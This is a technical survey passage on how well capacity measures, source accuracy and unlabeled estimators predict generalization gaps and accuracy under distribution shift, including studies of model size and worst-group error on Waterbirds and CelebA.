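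All of these networks were fairly small, and the test data came from the same distribution as the training data. Later researchers ran similar tests on corrupted images.

### 24 measures in their worst settings

Dziugaite and colleagues built on this experiment but objected to averaging. They trained similar convolutional networks with five learning rates, five depths, five widths, four training set sizes and two datasets (CIFAR-10 and SVHN). They trained each of the 1,000 combinations ten times with different random seeds.

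They then compared combinations that differed in exactly one setting, such as three blocks versus four, and called each comparison an environment. Ten runs on each side give 100 pairs of networks, and the **sign-error** is the share of these pairs in which the measure wrongly predicts which network has the larger gap. There were 16,000 environments and 1.6 million pairs, counting each comparison in both directions.

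Some differences between generalization gaps are too small to measure reliably with 10,000 test images. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore ignored pairs whose gaps differed by less than about 2 percentage points, gave more weight to larger differences, and dropped environments with too little data left. This left only 328 of 4,000 width comparisons. Jiang and colleagues hadn't filtered out these pairs, which may help explain why even their best sharpness measure had a $\psi$ of only 0.269 for width.

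Each of the 24 measures tested had a sign-error of 100 percent in at least one environment, where a coin flip would have been wrong half the time.

The failures depended on which setting changed:

- **Training set size.** Most measures correctly predicted that more data would reduce the gap. The exceptions included products of Frobenius norms, which sometimes grew with more data in shallow, narrow networks. This is the same kind of failure that Nagarajan and Kolter had found.
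- **Depth.** Every measure failed completely in some environments, and many failed in most of them. The PAC-Bayes measure based on magnitude-aware noise worked well for going from three blocks to four but failed for going from four to five. Nearly all its failures were on CIFAR-10.
- **Width.** Every measure had a worst-case sign-error close to 100 percent.
- **Learning rate.** Norm-based measures did better than the others.

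The results for depth matter because depth strongly influenced the 2019 scores. Jiang and colleagues had found several measures with a $\psi$ above 0.8 for depth on CIFAR-10. In the new experiment, no measure did much better than chance for depth on CIFAR-10, even on average. The networks in the two studies differed in several ways, such as dropout, which most of the 2019 networks used and none of the new ones did. Both studies found that the path norm and some sharpness-based PAC-Bayes measures did well on average, and that spectral measures did poorly.

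### Averages or worst cases

The two ways of scoring can rank two measures in opposite orders. Suppose measure X has a sign-error of 10 percent in nine environments and 100 percent in a tenth, while measure Y has a sign-error of 30 percent in all ten. X has the better average, 19 percent, which corresponds to a $\Psi$ of 0.62. Y has an average of 30 percent and a $\Psi$ of 0.40, but its worst case is only 30 percent, compared with 100 percent for X.

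Dziugaite and colleagues would prefer Y as a theory of generalization. They argue that a theory should be judged by its weakest prediction, and that someone who sees only X's average would never learn about the tenth environment. They also argue that if a measure causally determined the gap, it would predict the gap correctly after any change, so one consistent failure is evidence that something else is involved. An average, by contrast, depends on how many easy and hard comparisons the researchers happened to include.

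A single bad environment among thousands gives a measure the maximum worst-case error. All 24 measures received the same score, so the worst case over all environments didn't help to choose among them. Dziugaite and colleagues therefore also reported the sign-error that each measure stayed below in 90 percent of environments, and looked for narrower ranges of settings in which a measure was reliable. On SVHN alone, some measures were quite reliable in 90 percent of environments.

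They also tested whether a measure could predict the size of the gap after a suitable rescaling. Many measures had a smaller worst-case error than predicting the same gap for every network. The best included the path norm and PAC-Bayes measures based on sharpness. Average errors were nearly the same for all the measures, so worst-case error was more useful for comparing them.

X might still be the more useful measure for choosing among many ordinary training settings, since its average performance would matter more than occasional mistakes. But its good average would give little assurance about a single important decision in an unfamiliar setting.

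### A competition to predict the gap

Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020), in *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*, set up a contest at a machine learning conference to let other researchers test new measures. Teams submitted code that took a trained network and its training data and returned a number, which was supposed to be higher for networks with larger gaps. The code ran on collections of networks that the teams had never seen, and the results on four final collections determined the winner. All the networks fit their training data almost perfectly, but their test accuracy could differ by up to 20 percentage points even with the same architecture.

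The organizers scored entries by conditional mutual information, which Jiang and colleagues had also used in 2019. It measures how much knowing which of two networks has the higher measure helps in guessing which has the larger gap. Suppose that a measure ranks a share $p$ of pairs correctly and that each network in a pair is equally likely to have the larger gap and the higher measure. The score is then

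$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The score is 0 for a measure that orders 50 percent of pairs correctly, 0.19 for 75 percent and 0.53 for 90 percent. To check that a measure does more than track a setting such as depth, the organizers also calculated the score within groups of networks that shared one or more settings, and used the lowest result.

A measure that is right for 10 percent of pairs also scores 0.53, because one could reverse its predictions. The spectral bound therefore did better on this score in 2019 than the other norms in the table above, even though it tended to rank pairs in the wrong order. Magnitude-aware sharpness did best with 0.054, which corresponds to ranking only about 64 percent of pairs correctly in the least favorable grouping. The parameter count and the VC dimension scored zero because they add no information once depth and width are known.

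*Representation Based Complexity Measures for Predicting Generalization in Deep Learning* (Natekar and Sharma, 2020) describes the winning entry, which multiplies two numbers. The first is how often the network mislabels an equal blend of two training images from the same class. The second is the Davies–Bouldin index, which compares how spread out each class is inside the network with how far apart the classes are. The index is low when the network keeps each class in a tight, separate cluster.

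They also compared several measures on the two practice collections, which contained 150 networks in total. In this table, 100 is the maximum score:

| Measure | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|
| VC dimension | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Product of spectral norms ÷ margin | 1.54 | 5.13 |
| Product of Frobenius norms ÷ margin | 2.84 | 4.92 |
| Sharpness | 1.77 | 15.85 |
| Winning entry | 0.00 | 32.05 |
| Margin on altered training images | 5.73 | 44.60 |

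Good results on one collection of networks were a poor guide to results on another. The winning entry scored zero on the CIFAR-10 practice networks, no better than the VC dimension. On the four final collections it scored 43.99 (flowers), 12.59 (pets), 9.24 (clothing) and 25.86 (CIFAR-10 with augmented training images). The margin on altered images, which measures margins after flips, zooms and contrast changes, scored higher than the winning entry on both practice collections but lower on all four final ones.

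The winning entry, by Natekar and Sharma, tested how a network handled slightly unfamiliar images made from its own training data. It isn't a capacity measure in the classical sense, because it doesn't measure the number or size of the weights. It is more like a substitute for held-out data than a measure of how many patterns a network could fit.

### Weight norms and fractal dimension

New capacity measures kept appearing after the competition, including some based on the path the weights follow during training. A smooth path has dimension 1, but a very irregular one can have a higher, fractional dimension. Theorists had proved generalization bounds that grow with this fractal dimension, and in experiments it had appeared to rise with the generalization gap.

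Tan, García-Redondo and colleagues tested two versions of the idea more widely in *On the Limitations of Fractal Dimension as a Measure of Generalization* (2024). Fractal dimension failed to predict the generalization gap for networks that started from poor initial weights. It also correlated less strongly with the gap than the ordinary norm of the final weights, one of the oldest and simplest capacity measures.

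That result is more informative about fractal dimension than about the norm. In the 2019 experiment, the parameter norm ranked only about 54 percent of pairs correctly, so a measure that does worse than the norm may have little predictive value. But the two experiments used different networks, and the norm could be a better predictor among those that Tan and colleagues trained. Either way, a new measure should at least outperform the norm on the same networks before anyone treats its correlation with the gap as support for a new theory.

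## 2019 to 2025: when ordinary test accuracy predicts accuracy on shifted data

The tests of 2019 and 2020 did not let capacity measures use held-out source data, because those data would have revealed the result to be predicted. When the goal is to predict accuracy on shifted data, using accuracy on held-out source data is legitimate, and it is easy to measure. On many shifts it predicts so well that a capacity measure can add little. On others it is nearly useless, and sometimes the model with higher source accuracy does worse on the shifted data.

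### New test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

By 2019, researchers had been comparing models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for about a decade, so some of the apparent progress could have come from picking models that happened to suit those images. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this by collecting 2,000 new test images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the same image sources and labeling instructions as the creators of the original test sets.

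All the models did worse on the new images, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by roughly 11 to 14 on ImageNet. But their order barely changed. The best CIFAR-10 model stayed in first place, although its accuracy fell from 98.4 to 95.5 percent. In percent, simple formulas gave a good approximation of the new accuracy:

$$\text{CIFAR-10: } 1.69 \times \text{original} - 72.7 \qquad \text{ImageNet: } 1.11 \times \text{original} - 20.2$$

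A CIFAR-10 model with 90 percent accuracy on the original test images would therefore get about 79 percent on the new ones, a drop of 11 points, and a model with 95 percent would get about 88, a drop of 7. If years of tuning on the original images had caused these drops, one would expect the more accurate model to lose more, since the newest models had the most opportunity to benefit from that tuning.

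Chance can't explain the drop either, because with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one point. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images came from a slightly different distribution, despite their efforts to copy the old one. They had asked crowd workers which images showed a given class, and models were more accurate on images that more workers had selected. By changing only how often workers must have selected an image for it to be included, they could make average ImageNet accuracy 11.8 points lower than on the original test set or 2.1 points higher, even though all the labels were correct in both cases.

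### One line for thousands of models

*Accuracy on the Line* tested whether this regularity holds for larger shifts and other kinds of models. The researchers trained about 3,000 models, from logistic regression, nearest neighbors and random forests to recent convolutional networks, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on source data. The last column below gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in accuracy on shifted data that a straight line accounts for.

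| Source data | Shifted data | Models | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | New test set of Recht and colleagues | 1,060 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | Same classes, photographs from ImageNet (CINIC-10) | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10 | Artificial fog | 790 | 0.990 |
| ImageNet | New test set of Recht and colleagues | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018 | 162 | 0.984 |
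| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, pretrained networks | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Other cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

(The satellite row uses accuracy in the worst region of the world. The wildlife rows use an F1 score that gives rare species the same weight as common ones.)

These fits use the probit scale, which replaces an accuracy $a$ with $\Phi^{-1}(a)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. On this scale 50 percent becomes 0, 84.1 percent becomes 1 and 97.7 percent becomes 2. A straight line through the raw accuracies can't hold over the whole range. The CIFAR-10 formula above, for example, predicts a negative accuracy for any model that scores below 43 percent on the original images. The probit scale has no upper or lower limit, so a line on it never predicts an impossible accuracy.

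Recht and colleagues give a simple model in which the probit scale is exactly right. Suppose that each classifier has a skill $s$, each image has a difficulty $t$, and the classifier labels the image correctly with probability $\Phi(s-t)$. If the difficulties in a test set are normally distributed with mean $m$ and variance $v$, the accuracy is

$$\Phi\left(\frac{s-m}{\sqrt{v+1}}\right).$$

The probit of the accuracy is a linear function of skill on any such test set, so the probits on two test sets are linear functions of each other. Suppose the new images lower every classifier's probit by 0.5. A classifier with 84.1 percent accuracy on the old images falls to 69.1 percent, while one with 97.7 percent falls only to 93.3 percent. Better models lose fewer percentage points even though the increase in difficulty is the same for all of them.

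### A Gaussian model of the line

*Accuracy on the Line* offers another explanation, which starts from the inputs. There are two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, and each input is $y\mu$ plus independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each of $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies $\mu$ by $\alpha$ and the noise by $\gamma$, and it moves the class centers by $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. For a linear classifier with weights $\theta$, this gives

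$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{shifted accuracy}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{source accuracy}) + \frac{\beta}{\gamma\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}.$$

The first term is a line with slope $\alpha/\gamma$. The second differs between classifiers, but if training used no information about $\Delta$, the weights are almost perpendicular to it, because two unrelated directions in a high-dimensional space nearly always are. With 100,000 dimensions, the last fraction is typically about 0.003. All such linear classifiers therefore lie almost exactly on one line, whatever the size of their weights. With $\alpha = 0.7$ and $\gamma = 1$, a source accuracy of 97.7 percent corresponds to a shifted accuracy of 91.9 percent, and 84.1 percent corresponds to 75.8 percent.

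Older theory doesn't predict a linear relationship between source and shifted accuracy. Its bounds limit the difference between the two accuracies using a measure of the distance between the two distributions. If that distance is large, the bounds allow almost any shifted accuracy, so they can predict shifted accuracy only when it is close to source accuracy. In these experiments, shifted accuracy was much lower than source accuracy but still predictable.

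The Gaussian model is far simpler than real images, and the proof covers only linear classifiers. But it suggests where to expect exceptions, such as when the training data contain information about the shift or the shift changes the shape of the noise.

### What the line implies for parameter counts

If all models lie on one line, a model's size affects its accuracy on shifted data only by changing its source accuracy. *Accuracy on the Line* tested this on CIFAR-10 by varying the depth of ResNets from 18 to 101 layers and the size of random-feature models from one feature to 16,384. It also varied the learning rate and weight decay. The models stayed on the same line, with an $R^2$ of 0.99. Training for longer or changing the number of training images, from 1,000 to 40,000, also moved models only along the line.

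Some of the ImageNet models that Recht and colleagues tested illustrate the point. The last column applies their formula to the original accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Original accuracy | New accuracy | Prediction from original accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 144 million | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.2% |
| AlexNet | 61 million | 56.5% | 44.0% | 42.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 60 million | 78.3% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
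| DenseNet-161 | 29 million | 77.1% | 65.3% | 65.4% |

AlexNet and ResNet-152 have almost the same number of parameters, but their accuracies on the new images are 23 points apart. Accuracy on the original test images predicts all four results to within 1.5 points.

The same reasoning applies to norms, margins and sharpness. On these shifts, a capacity measure could improve on source accuracy as a predictor only by predicting how far a model lies from the line, and most models lie so close to it that the improvement would be small.

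### Effective robustness

A model above the line does better on shifted data than its source accuracy would suggest. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call this distance **effective robustness**:

$$\rho = \text{shifted accuracy} - \beta(\text{source accuracy}),$$

where $\beta$ is the shifted accuracy that the line for ordinary models predicts. For example, the ImageNet formula predicts 63 percent on the new images for a model with 75 percent on the old ones. If the model gets 69 percent instead, its effective robustness is 6 points.

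A model can gain effective robustness while getting worse on both test sets. For example, a CIFAR-10 model with 95 percent accuracy on the old images and 87.9 percent on the new ones is on the line. Replacing a random tenth of its answers with random guesses lowers its accuracy to 86.5 percent on the old images and 80.1 percent on the new ones. The line predicts only 73.5 percent on the new images for a model with 86.5 percent on the old ones, so the guessing adds 6.6 points of effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is the change in a model's shifted accuracy when a technique is applied to it.

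"Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification" evaluated 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that other researchers had designed or trained to be robust. Most of the robustness techniques had little or no effect on new, unaltered photographs. Training on adversarial examples, images with tiny changes designed to fool the network, was a partial exception. On a test of consistency across neighboring video frames, models trained this way averaged 6.7 points above the accuracy predicted from their ordinary test accuracy (effective robustness), but 8.5 points below the same kind of network with ordinary training (relative robustness).

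Robustness to artificial changes was also a poor predictor of robustness on new photographs. Effective robustness on corrupted images, such as blurred or noisy ones, had a correlation of 0.24 with effective robustness on the new ImageNet test set. For adversarial examples, the correlation was −0.05.

Most of the accurate models above the line were trained on much more data than the standard ImageNet training set. Their gains were small, such as 2.1 points for a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes instead of 1,000 and 1.5 points for networks trained on a billion Instagram images. The amount of data alone doesn't explain these gains, because a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images was slightly below the line, at −0.23 points. When Taori and colleagues trained on random fractions of ImageNet, down to one thirty-second, accuracy fell but effective robustness didn't change.

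### CLIP and the training data

Much larger gains came in 2021 with CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP's accuracy fell by only about 6 points on the new ImageNet test set, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. OpenAI's researchers had already found that a CLIP model's size and architecture didn't affect its robustness. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested the remaining explanations.

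Unlike earlier models, CLIP learned from captions instead of class labels. To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues recovered the Flickr captions for 463,622 ImageNet images. They trained one set of models on the images with captions and another on the same images with class labels. Both sets fell on roughly the same line relating ordinary test accuracy to accuracy on shifted data, and neither came close to CLIP's robustness.

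They then switched to a collection of 15 million Flickr photographs and removed most of the language. They trained a network on the images alone and fine-tuned it on the 11 percent of photographs whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet class. It reached 35.7 percent accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8 percent on the shifted datasets. A CLIP model trained on all the photographs and captions reached 37.9 and 19.9 percent. The two models had similar effective robustness, and both did better on the shifted datasets than ImageNet-trained models with the same ImageNet accuracy. The text prompts and the training objective didn't explain CLIP's robustness either.

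Fang and colleagues conclude that CLIP's robustness comes from its more diverse training images. Their experiments support this well, but the models they tested were much less accurate than the best CLIP models. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still describes the cause as an open question.

Fine-tuning can remove the advantage of broader data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, networks trained on ImageNet were above the line when they classified CIFAR-10 images without further training. After fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, such networks were more accurate but back on the line. On the wildlife photographs, however, fine-tuned networks followed a different line from networks trained from scratch.

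These results also limit what a parameter count can predict. Two networks with the same size and source accuracy can differ by several percentage points on shifted data because one trained on more varied images.

### Noise that breaks the line

*Accuracy on the Line* found a poor fit, with an $R^2$ of 0.44, when the shift was random noise added to CIFAR-10 images. The Gaussian model suggests why. Suppose a classifier can use either of two features. The first has mean $\pm 2$ and standard deviation 1, the second has mean $\pm 0.2$ and standard deviation 0.1, and the sign of the mean gives the class. Each feature alone gives a source accuracy of 97.7 percent. If noise with standard deviation 1 is added to both, the classifier that uses the first feature still gets 92.1 percent right, but the one that uses the second gets only 57.9 percent, because the noise is much larger than its signal.

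If the added noise is instead proportional to each feature's variation, both classifiers lose the same amount and the linear relationship returns. The researchers tested this prediction by adding noise with the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, and $R^2$ rose to 0.93.

In this setting, the norm of the weights might identify the fragile classifier when source accuracy can't. That classifier uses the second feature, so it needs a weight ten times as large to produce the same output. *Accuracy on the Line* notes that penalizing the squared weights improves robustness here.

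### Hospitals and near-duplicate images

On Camelyon17-WILDS, the lymph node images, models with a source accuracy of 95 percent ranged from about 50 percent accuracy, which is chance level, to 95 percent at the new hospital. $R^2$ was 0.40, and averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't raise it. Stopping training when accuracy on held-out source images was highest raised $R^2$ to 0.77 for the averaged results. Randomly altering the colors of training images, to imitate differences in how hospitals stain tissue, raised it to 0.77 for single runs and 0.95 for averages.

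Part of the problem may be that the shifted patches come from only ten slides, and patches from the same slide look alike. The researchers simulated this with a test set of 10,000 altered copies of a few CIFAR-10 images. $R^2$ was as low as 0.66 with very few distinct images, compared with 0.94 with hundreds per class.

Source accuracy can also be a misleading predictor of performance elsewhere when the source test set contains near-duplicates of training images. An earlier version of the wildlife dataset split photographs at random, so pictures from the same burst could land in both the training set and the source test set. With this split, pretrained networks all had high source accuracy but very different accuracy on new cameras.

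### When higher source accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy

The line can even slope downward. For example, a classifier might recognize an animal by its shape, which works for 85 percent of both source and shifted images, or by its background, which works for 90 percent of source images but only 10 percent of shifted ones. If it uses the background for a random fifth of images and shape for the rest, its source accuracy rises from 85 to 86 percent and its shifted accuracy falls from 85 to 70. Choosing among such models by source accuracy will favor the ones that depend most on the background.

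Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, looked for inverse correlations between source and shifted accuracy in real data. They took ten networks that the creators of the lymph node dataset had trained with different random seeds, and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, more training slightly raised source accuracy and lowered shifted accuracy. They also trained last layers with an extra penalty that pushed them to rely on different features. The resulting models varied much more, and across them shifted accuracy first rose with source accuracy and then fell.

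Teney and colleagues argue that earlier studies missed the pattern because of the models they compared. Pooling all ten networks and keeping only the last layers trained for ten passes produces a vertical line of points, as an earlier study had found. Differences between the networks hide the downward slope within each one.

Ordinary training on the lymph node images produced a narrow range of source accuracies, and the clearest trade-offs came from models that few people would train in practice. But Teney and colleagues also found inverse correlations between source and shifted accuracy on four of five other datasets, without the special penalty. One was Waterbirds, where the background usually matches the type of bird, and another consisted of research papers from different years. In both, the training pass with the best source accuracy was often not the one with the best shifted accuracy.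 *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) examines noisy data, which can also disrupt the usual relationship.

A positive linear relationship between ordinary and shifted accuracy on one shift therefore does not guarantee the same relationship on a very different shift. It is better evidence for similar shifts, since the same CIFAR-10 models showed linear relationships on several re-collected test sets.

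### Estimating accuracy without labels

Several methods estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled shifted data, such as images from a new hospital. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of these methods on 29 shifted datasets, using 1,444 trained models.

Average thresholded confidence, one of the simplest methods for predicting accuracy on shifted data, uses the probability that a model assigns to its own answer. If the model is right on 90 percent of labeled source images, the threshold is the confidence level that 90 percent of those images exceed. If only 75 percent of the new images exceed it, the predicted accuracy is 75 percent.

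The agreement method relies on the finding that, on many shifts, the rate at which two models give the same answer follows nearly the same line as their accuracy. Measuring agreement takes no labels, so one can fit the line to agreement rates and use it to estimate shifted accuracy from source accuracy.

Neighborhood invariance measures how often a model gives the same answer for slightly altered versions of an image. COTT uses optimal transport to calculate how much the labels a model predicts on the new images would have to change to match the true labels in the source data.

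These four did best overall. The table gives Spearman's rho between the estimates and the actual accuracies of the models:

| Shifted data | Confidence threshold | Agreement | Invariance | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 |
| ImageNet, new test set | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Satellite images, later years | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
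| Wildlife, new cameras | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Lymph nodes, new hospital | 0.30 | −0.64 | −0.51 | 0.67 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.22 | 0.47 | −0.19 | −0.88 |
| Chest X-rays, worst group | 0.05 | −0.53 | −0.79 | −0.85 |

Agreement had a rho above 0.7 on 20 of the 29 datasets, and the confidence threshold did on 19. Most of the methods worked well on artificial corruptions, which earlier studies had relied on heavily, but were much less reliable on natural shifts. Agreement ranked models backwards on the lymph node images, where ordinary and shifted test accuracy lack the clear linear relationship that the method depends on.

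The results were worst on subgroups for which a cue, such as the background, points to the wrong answer. Error on the worst such subgroup is called worst-group error. In a dataset of celebrity faces, for example, models learn to associate blond hair with women and confidently label blond men as not blond. Methods that rely on a model's confidence miss these mistakes. COTT also assumes that each class is about as common in one dataset as in the other, which is false for the X-ray subgroup because everyone in it is ill.

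Yu and colleagues didn't include plain source accuracy among the ten methods, so the benchmark doesn't show how much the unlabeled images add. On the new CIFAR-10 test set, the four methods had a rho of 0.72 to 0.85, a weaker relationship than the near-perfect line in *Accuracy on the Line*. That line covered everything from simple linear classifiers to the best networks, while Yu and colleagues ranked 57 modern networks, which are probably much closer in accuracy and harder to rank.

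Yu and colleagues also compared two architectures on a dataset of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Most methods' estimates ranked versions of ViT-B/16, a transformer, less accurately than versions of ResNet-50, which has less than a third as many parameters. The confidence threshold was the exception. They infer that the accuracy of larger models is generally harder to predict, but the two networks also differ in design, so this is weak evidence about size.

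## 2020 to 2026: larger networks on minority groups and across repeated runs

On many distribution shifts, as networks get larger, their accuracy on shifted data rises along with their accuracy on source data. Small subgroups can be an exception, because average error can fall while error on a rare kind of image rises. *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* (Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2020) reported this pattern as model size increased. *The Effect of Model Size on Worst-Group Generalization* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2021) reported that increasing model size did not harm performance on the worst-performing group and sometimes improved it. The results are compatible, mostly because the two teams trained their models differently.

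### Birds on the wrong background

Both teams used Waterbirds, a dataset made by pasting birds cut from photographs onto pictures of forests, oceans or lakes. A classifier has to decide whether each bird is a waterbird or a landbird. In the training data, most waterbirds are on water and most landbirds are on land, so the background predicts the label well even though it has nothing to do with the species. This is a **spurious correlation**, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but may not do so elsewhere.

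Bird type and background define four groups. The smallest group, waterbirds on land, has 56 of the 4,795 training images. Mislabeling every waterbird on land would add just 1.2 percentage points to a classifier's average error on data with the same mix, so researchers also report the worst-group error. The second dataset, CelebA, has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities, which the classifier sorts into blond and not blond. Most of the blond people are women, and only 1,387 images show blond men.

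### Wider networks made more mistakes on blond men

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all images. Sagawa and colleagues instead reweighted the loss, dividing each image's loss by its group's share of the training data so that all four groups count equally. Each waterbird on land gets a weight of about 86.

The CelebA experiments varied the width of a ten-layer ResNet from 1 to 96. The Waterbirds experiments passed the images through a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 and trained a linear classifier on up to 10,000 random features of its output.

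| Dataset | Model | Worst-group training error | Worst-group test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | Narrowest network | 12.4% | 25.6% |
| CelebA | Widest networks | 0% | over 60% |
| Waterbirds | 90 random features | 17.7% | 26.6% |
| Waterbirds | Enough features to fit all training images | 0% | 42.4% at best |

As the models grew, their average test error fell, but their error on the worst group rose. The widest CelebA networks labeled every blond man in the training set correctly but mislabeled more than half of the new ones. A capacity measure should rise with test error, so parameter count predicted the direction of the change in worst-group error but not in average error.

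### Memorizing the exceptions

A small network can't memorize many images. If it judged birds by their background, it would get the exceptions wrong, and reweighting increases the training loss from those mistakes. It therefore has to learn what the birds look like. A large network can fit the training data by using the background and memorizing the exceptions, or by using the bird and memorizing the images in which the bird is hard to recognize. Sagawa and colleagues hypothesized that training favors whichever solution requires less memorization.

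They tested this on 3,000 simulated examples, each with 100 core features and 100 spurious features. Each core feature is the label (+1 or −1) plus noise with variance 100. Each example also has an attribute (+1 or −1) that matches the label in 90 percent of examples, and each spurious feature is that attribute plus noise with variance 1.

A model that relies on the spurious features should have to memorize fewer examples than one that relies on the core features. Averaging the 100 core features leaves noise with a standard deviation of 1, so the average has the wrong sign for 16 percent of the examples, or about 476. Averaging the spurious features identifies the attribute almost perfectly, which gives the wrong label only for the 300 exceptions. In the simulation, the worst-group error of large models leveled off at around 55 percent, while the best small model reached 28.5 percent.

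The outcome depends on two properties of the data:

- **The majority fraction** is the share of examples in which the attribute matches the label. If it falls from 90 to 50 percent, the spurious features give the wrong label for 1,500 examples and the core features still for only 476. In the simulation with a majority fraction of 50 percent, large models had a lower worst-group error than small ones.
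- **The relative noise** is the variance of the core features divided by that of the spurious features. If both are equally noisy, the spurious features give the wrong label for about 681 examples, which again favors the core features. Sagawa and colleagues found that the harm from size grew with this ratio and disappeared when it was low enough.

These counts are only a rough guide, since a model can combine both kinds of feature.

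### The linear model

To prove that this can happen, Sagawa and colleagues analyzed a linear classifier with one core feature, one spurious feature and $N$ noise features:

$$x_{\text{core}} \sim \mathcal{N}(y, \sigma_{\text{core}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{spu}} \sim \mathcal{N}(a, \sigma_{\text{spu}}^2), \qquad x_{\text{noise}} \sim \mathcal{N}\!\left(0, \tfrac{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}{N} I\right),$$

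where $y$ is the label and $a$ the attribute. When $N$ is large, the classifier can memorize an example by putting weight on its noise, as in Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example.

Memorizing examples makes the weights larger. Up to scale, training without regularization approaches the support vector machine's solution, the one with the smallest norm. With $n$ training examples, of which $n_{\min}$ are exceptions, the squared norms satisfy

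$$\text{best using only the spurious feature: } \|w\|^2 \le \gamma_1^2 + \frac{\gamma_2\, n_{\min}}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2} \qquad\quad \text{any using only the core feature: } \|w\|^2 \ge \frac{\gamma_3\, n}{\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2},$$

where the $\gamma$s are positive constants. If exceptions are rare enough, the spurious feature gives the smaller norm.

The theorem requires that at most one example in 2,001 is an exception, the core feature is noisy and the spurious feature is almost noiseless. Under these and some technical conditions, a classifier with enough noise features has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. With no noise features, reweighted training can keep that error below one quarter on such data. The required majority fraction is far more extreme than in Waterbirds or the simulation, so the theorem shows that the mechanism is possible but not that it explains the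 image results. Sagawa and colleagues mention another possibility, that training avoids the core pattern because it is more complex than the spurious one.

The norm is a misleading predictor of worst-group error here, because the classifier with the smaller norm does worse on the exceptions. It can still correctly predict average error. In the simulated data, predicting from the spurious features alone gives the wrong label for 10 percent of examples, compared with 16 percent for the core features.

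Reweighting can't fix this once a model fits every training example, because the smallest-norm solution is the same whatever the weights. Discarding images until all groups are the same size changes the solution. This left only 3.4 percent of CelebA and 4.6 percent of Waterbirds, but larger models then had lower average and worst-group errors than smaller ones. On CelebA, a large network trained this way had a worst-group error of 15.1 percent, 10 percentage points lower than the best reweighted network. But its average error was 11.1 percent, while ordinary training on all the images could reach 4.6 percent.

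### Why Pham and colleagues found no harm

Pham and colleagues varied the depth and width of several standard image networks and of the language model BERT, using ordinary training without reweighting. They used Waterbirds, two CelebA tasks and MultiNLI, in which a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. In MultiNLI, negation words such as "never" are a spurious cue for contradiction.

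Size made little difference to worst-group error in networks trained from random initial weights. Larger pretrained networks had lower worst-group error on Waterbirds and MultiNLI, but size made little difference on CelebA. On Waterbirds, switching from a pretrained ResNet-18 to a pretrained ResNet-152 reduced worst-group error by about 18 percent.

Reweighting explains much of the apparent conflict. When Sagawa and colleagues used ordinary training instead, worst-group error was high at every model size, above 50 percent on CelebA and about 44 percent on Waterbirds. Small models did well only with reweighting, so larger models could do much worse than small ones only in that setting. Models can also perform poorly even when increasing their size does not hurt. Pham and colleagues report a worst-group error of 61 percent on Waterbirds for ordinary training, compared with 15 percent in earlier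 work for group DRO, a method that uses group labels to minimize the worst group's loss.

The range of model sizes also affects the results. Sagawa and colleagues started with models too small to fit the training data, and the harm they found came largely from making models big enough to fit it. Pham and colleagues mostly compared networks that already reached nearly 100 percent training accuracy.

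The remaining difference is pretraining. A larger pretrained network may have learned better features from ImageNet, whereas adding random features to the output of a fixed ResNet-18 gives the classifier no new information about the image. *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) provides some support for the value of ImageNet features. It reports a worst-group accuracy of 88.7 percent on Waterbirds after training only a new last layer on balanced groups, without fine-tuning the pretrained network on that dataset. The ImageNet features therefore already distinguished the birds well.

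Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared the two kinds of training directly. Their controlled shifts included spurious correlations, rare attributes and attributes missing from the training data. The natural shifts came from wildlife cameras, satellite images and the lymph node images. The table gives average accuracy on shifted data:

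| Training | Shifts | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From scratch | Controlled | 62.4% | 60.1% | 57.0% |
| From scratch | Natural | 53.9% | 52.6% | 47.0% |
| Pretrained | Controlled | 81.5% | 82.6% | 80.0% |
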